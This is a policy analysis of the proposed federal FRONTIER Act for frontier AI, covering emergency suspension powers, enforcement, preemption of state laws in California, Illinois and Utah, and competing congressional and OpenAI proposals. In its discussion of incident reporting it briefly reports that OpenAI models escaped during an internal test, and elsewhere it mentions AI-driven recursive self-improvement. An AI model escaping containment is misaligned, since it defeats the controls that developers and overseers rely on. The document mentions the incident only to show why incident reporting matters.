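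The bill does not require a federal agency to test a model before release, and it does not mention CAISI or the NSA. The reviewers would not need security clearances. Someone who opposes state laws because they think cleared federal specialists are the best judges of the risks would find little in this bill that puts those specialists in charge.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has under its frontier AI law. A developer served with a temporary order would have 10 days to request a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse within 45 days of being served unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up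 to ten years.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could not have restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June on that ground without following it. Officials could still try to justify such an order on other grounds, such as export control.

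### Who could sue

The U.S. attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Unlike the state laws, the bill would also penalize smaller frontier developers that fail to report incidents.

State attorneys general could sue for the same penalties if they signed up to receive the federal reports. Even states with no frontier AI law could then enforce the federal duties. Utah's attorney general, for example, could sue without waiting for Utah's legislature to pass a bill.

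But the federal government would keep priority. If the U.S. attorney general sued a company first, no state could sue it over the same violations while that case was pending. If a state had sued first, a federal suit would pause the state's case. A federal administration friendly to a developer might therefore settle for a small sum and leave the states with nothing to pursue.

### What section 9(b) takes from the states

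Under section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and reports of safety incidents to government. These areas make up most of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The bill does not define "new". If it means duties that states create after the federal act, the three existing laws might survive. If it means any duty beyond those in the federal act, much of those laws' content would become unenforceable. The words "or enforce" favor the broader reading, as does the sponsors' aim. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A court would still have to settle the question, probably while developers were deciding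 which rules to follow.

The ban on state rules would also cover more companies than the federal duties would. Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model of any size. Suppose a startup uses 10^24 operations to train a specialized model for designing viruses. The federal bill would impose no duties on the startup, and section 9(b) would stop California from requiring it to disclose the model's catastrophic risks. Congress could close this gap by barring state rules only for developers that have the corresponding federal duties.

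Read literally, the bill could remove California's mild disclosure duties but leave room for much stricter state laws. A law that made developers liable for catastrophes, as SB 1047 would have done, might survive because it does not clearly concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. A flat ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models might also survive, although the bill does bar states from requiring certification or approval before release. Courts could still strike down such laws if they obstructed the federal scheme.

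Four savings clauses protect other state powers:

- States may enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California could probably continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI.
- States may regulate people and businesses that use AI, for example through privacy and civil rights law, but may not use those rules to tell developers how to build, test or release models.
- States may protect minors from harm caused by AI systems, including through age checks and parental controls.
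- States may decide which AI systems their own agencies buy and use. Illinois might refuse to buy from a developer without an outside audit, even if it could no longer require one by law.

The bill does not protect whistleblowers, and whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas it bars states from regulating. California's and Illinois's protections would therefore probably remain in force.

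### Trahan's revision

Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November 19 outline would turn section 9(b) into a federal floor that overrides weaker state laws. The full text had not appeared by the end of November, so it remains unclear who would compare the laws and how.

Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that the revision would also widen incident reporting and cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Developers would have to disclose such work and let auditors examine it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1.

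Trahan's position has changed since July, when she praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". A floor would still give them a common minimum, but it would not guarantee that they could ignore stricter state laws. She has more bargaining power now because her party won both chambers in November.

### Other plans in Congress and from OpenAI

OpenAI's June blueprint would have Congress adopt the parts that the three state laws share, then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep authority over subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. The plan would make CAISI evaluations compulsory once the center had the staff and equipment. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement.

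OpenAI asks for less than the FRONTIER Act on other points. The incident reports in its plan would cover deployed models, which might leave out a model that escaped during an internal test. OpenAI published the plan a month before its own models escaped during such a test, in an incident involving Hugging Face. But it wants protection for whistleblowers and opposes blanket legal immunity for developers.

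On the same day as Trahan's revision, Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and give the government emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Her support shows that a federal floor can attract at least one Republican, even if Obernolte does not accept Trahan's.

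In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing in September 2025. Their bill, S. 2938, would give the job to the Energy Department, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Of all these proposals, theirs comes closest to putting national security experts in charge of testing. The department would have to start its program within 90 days, and companies that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter lists no later action.

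Companion bills from the left, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further than disclosure and permanently ban superintelligence. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the bills would also restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws.

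Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to hold public charters, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority, advised by a council of state attorneys general, would approve the rest. Jayapal has published only a framework so far, and it does not define "AI company".

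### The votes in the new Congress

Every bill still pending expires when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on that bill beyond its referral to two House committees.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override the veto. A federal floor, which states could exceed, is easier to get through the House than a ceiling, but Trump has called for national preemption and may be harder to persuade.

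As of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on preemption or on whether to create a Senate committee for AI, AP reported. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely House speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes bipartisan support for compulsory risk frameworks but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Disclosure and incident reporting have the best chance of passing, since versions of both appear in bipartisan plans and in OpenAI's.

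### Illinois's audits and Utah's bill under four systems

The differences between these approaches are clearest when they are applied to particular state rules. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It also included a plan to protect children using popular chatbots and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but failed after the White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia plans to bring it back.

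Suppose Utah passes such a bill in the spring of 2027, and Congress then chooses one of four systems that takes effect on July 1, 2027:

| Federal system | Illinois's audits | Utah's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year freeze on state rules for AI development | Cannot start until July 2030 | Safety plans and incident reports wait until July 2030 |
| Ceiling, as in the July FRONTIER Act | Probably void, but most of the same companies face a federal audit | Safety plans and incident reports void; child protection and probably whistleblower rights survive |
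| Floor, as in Trahan's revision | Survive if more protective than the federal audit | The 15-day deadline gives way to the federal 72 hours; most of the rest survives |
| Federal testing with state enforcement | Survive, and auditors can use federal test results | Survives, but Utah does not test models |

Under the freeze, companies would skip about two and a half years of Illinois audits, which the state could then start unless Congress extended the freeze. Utah would also have to wait, though it could argue that its chatbot rules covered the product, not its development. Companies would find the freeze easy to understand if Congress defined "development" clearly, but the freeze alone would not replace the state rules with any federal safeguard.

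A federal standard that states could not exceed would replace much of the state regulation it overrode. Large developers under the federal definition would need an audit by July 1, 2028, six months after Illinois's requirement was due to begin. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would not need either audit. Illinois's attorney general could enforce the federal audit requirement, but the state's legislature could not add to it.

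A floor would let Illinois keep auditing that company. For larger developers, the state and federal audits would be so similar that one report might satisfy both. Utah's slower deadline would disappear, but Utah would lose nothing, because a company following the federal rule would already have written the report before that deadline.

The fourth system would divide the work according to what each government can do well. If federal testers found that a model gives useful help with nuclear weapons design, they could tell the company and the states that the model had failed, without revealing the secret details. An Illinois auditor would then check whether the company had applied the safeguards it promised for such a result, and Utah could fine the company if it concealed the result. State courts would decide claims for harm.

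No bill adopts exactly this division. The FRONTIER Act gives state attorneys general a role in enforcement but doesn't provide for federal testing before release. OpenAI's plan includes that testing but would take disclosure rules away from the states. Congress could combine the two, but it would need to give the testers far more money than CAISI has now and require developers to submit their models. It would also have to settle disputes between state and federal authority, such as whether a state auditor may question a federal test.

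### Preemption before the federal system is ready

In June, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen criticized the Great American AI Act because it would replace state action with "future federal testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks that do not yet exist", according to Gizmodo. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem.

Section 9(b) has no delayed effective date, so if Trump signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the states might lose their rules that day. The federal system for receiving incident reports would not be due until December 28, so for about six months developers might not have to report ordinary incidents to anyone. The first frameworks and audits would not be due until July 2028. The duty to hire a verification organization would begin later still, a year after the first one becomes available.

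The assessment methods are not ready either. Khan's critique for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's plan as a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". Severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits all depend on methods researchers have yet to develop. A law can set a deadline for an assessment, but the assessors may not know how to do it well by then.

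Supporters of private verification see this as a reason to begin it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that small research groups such as METR and Apollo Research depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. Licensing would attract money and talent to the field. The FRONTIER Act would also give licensed reviewers a legal right to documents, staff and systems, which could help them more than extra funding.

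That is a good argument for creating the federal scheme, but not for removing state rules on its first day. Congress could let each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty took effect. Such a delay would be consistent with OpenAI's plan, which also puts preemption after a comprehensive federal framework is in place.

### Deciding which law is more protective

A federal floor requires someone to judge whether a state's law is at least as strict as the federal one. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one if everything else is equal, but laws often differ in several ways. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours but covered every loss of control. The state would then have a stricter deadline but a weaker definition of what must be reported. A very short deadline could also reduce safety if engineers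 had to write a report while still trying to stop the model.

Congress could make the comparison easier by applying it to one duty at a time. In this example, a company would report within 24 hours after an injury and within 72 hours otherwise. The federal privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) offers a precedent. It preserves state laws that are "more stringent" and defines that term to include, for instance, giving patients greater access to their own records. Lawyers still argue over particular cases, but hospitals have worked under this system for more than 20 years.

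It also matters who decides whether a state law is more protective. If Congress left that decision to the Under Secretary, an administration opposed to state AI laws could find that few of them qualify. Courts would be more independent but slower, and different courts might disagree. Congress could let a state law stand while a court considered it, provided a company could obey both the state and federal laws.

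### Keeping one report for several governments

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told the December panel that preemption was not a goal in itself. "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" he said, according to Keith. A federal floor does not guarantee such an approach, because it would replace weaker state rules but all 50 states could still add different duties above it.

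Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC replied that a strong federal law could serve as the common standard, and that courts could resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules under existing preemption doctrine. States would probably have less reason to add duties if Congress adopted the best ones first. But that would not satisfy a company facing several duties that were compatible but expensive. Congress could limit the number of versions by borrowing the two-standard rule from car emission law.

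SB 53's clause on federal incident-reporting rules offers another way to reduce duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is equivalent to or stricter than the state's reporting rules, and a developer can then tell the office that it will follow that standard instead. A federal standard can qualify even if it doesn't require a separate report to the state. A developer that breaks the federal standard after choosing to follow it also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

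The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline and broader definition of an incident would make it a good candidate for designation. The office could also designate voluntary federal guidance if it was strict enough, and a developer that chose to follow that guidance would then be legally required to do so in California.

This arrangement works if federal law sets a floor, but it has no purpose if federal law sets a ceiling that voids California's reporting rule. It also covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to meet California's requirements for its safety framework and transparency reports. Illinois could accept compliance with the FRONTIER Act in place of compliance with its own entire act, because the bill includes independent audits. If both states used these powers, a large developer could send most of its reports to one federal office, and California and Illinois would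 keep the right to enforce the rules if federal officials did not.
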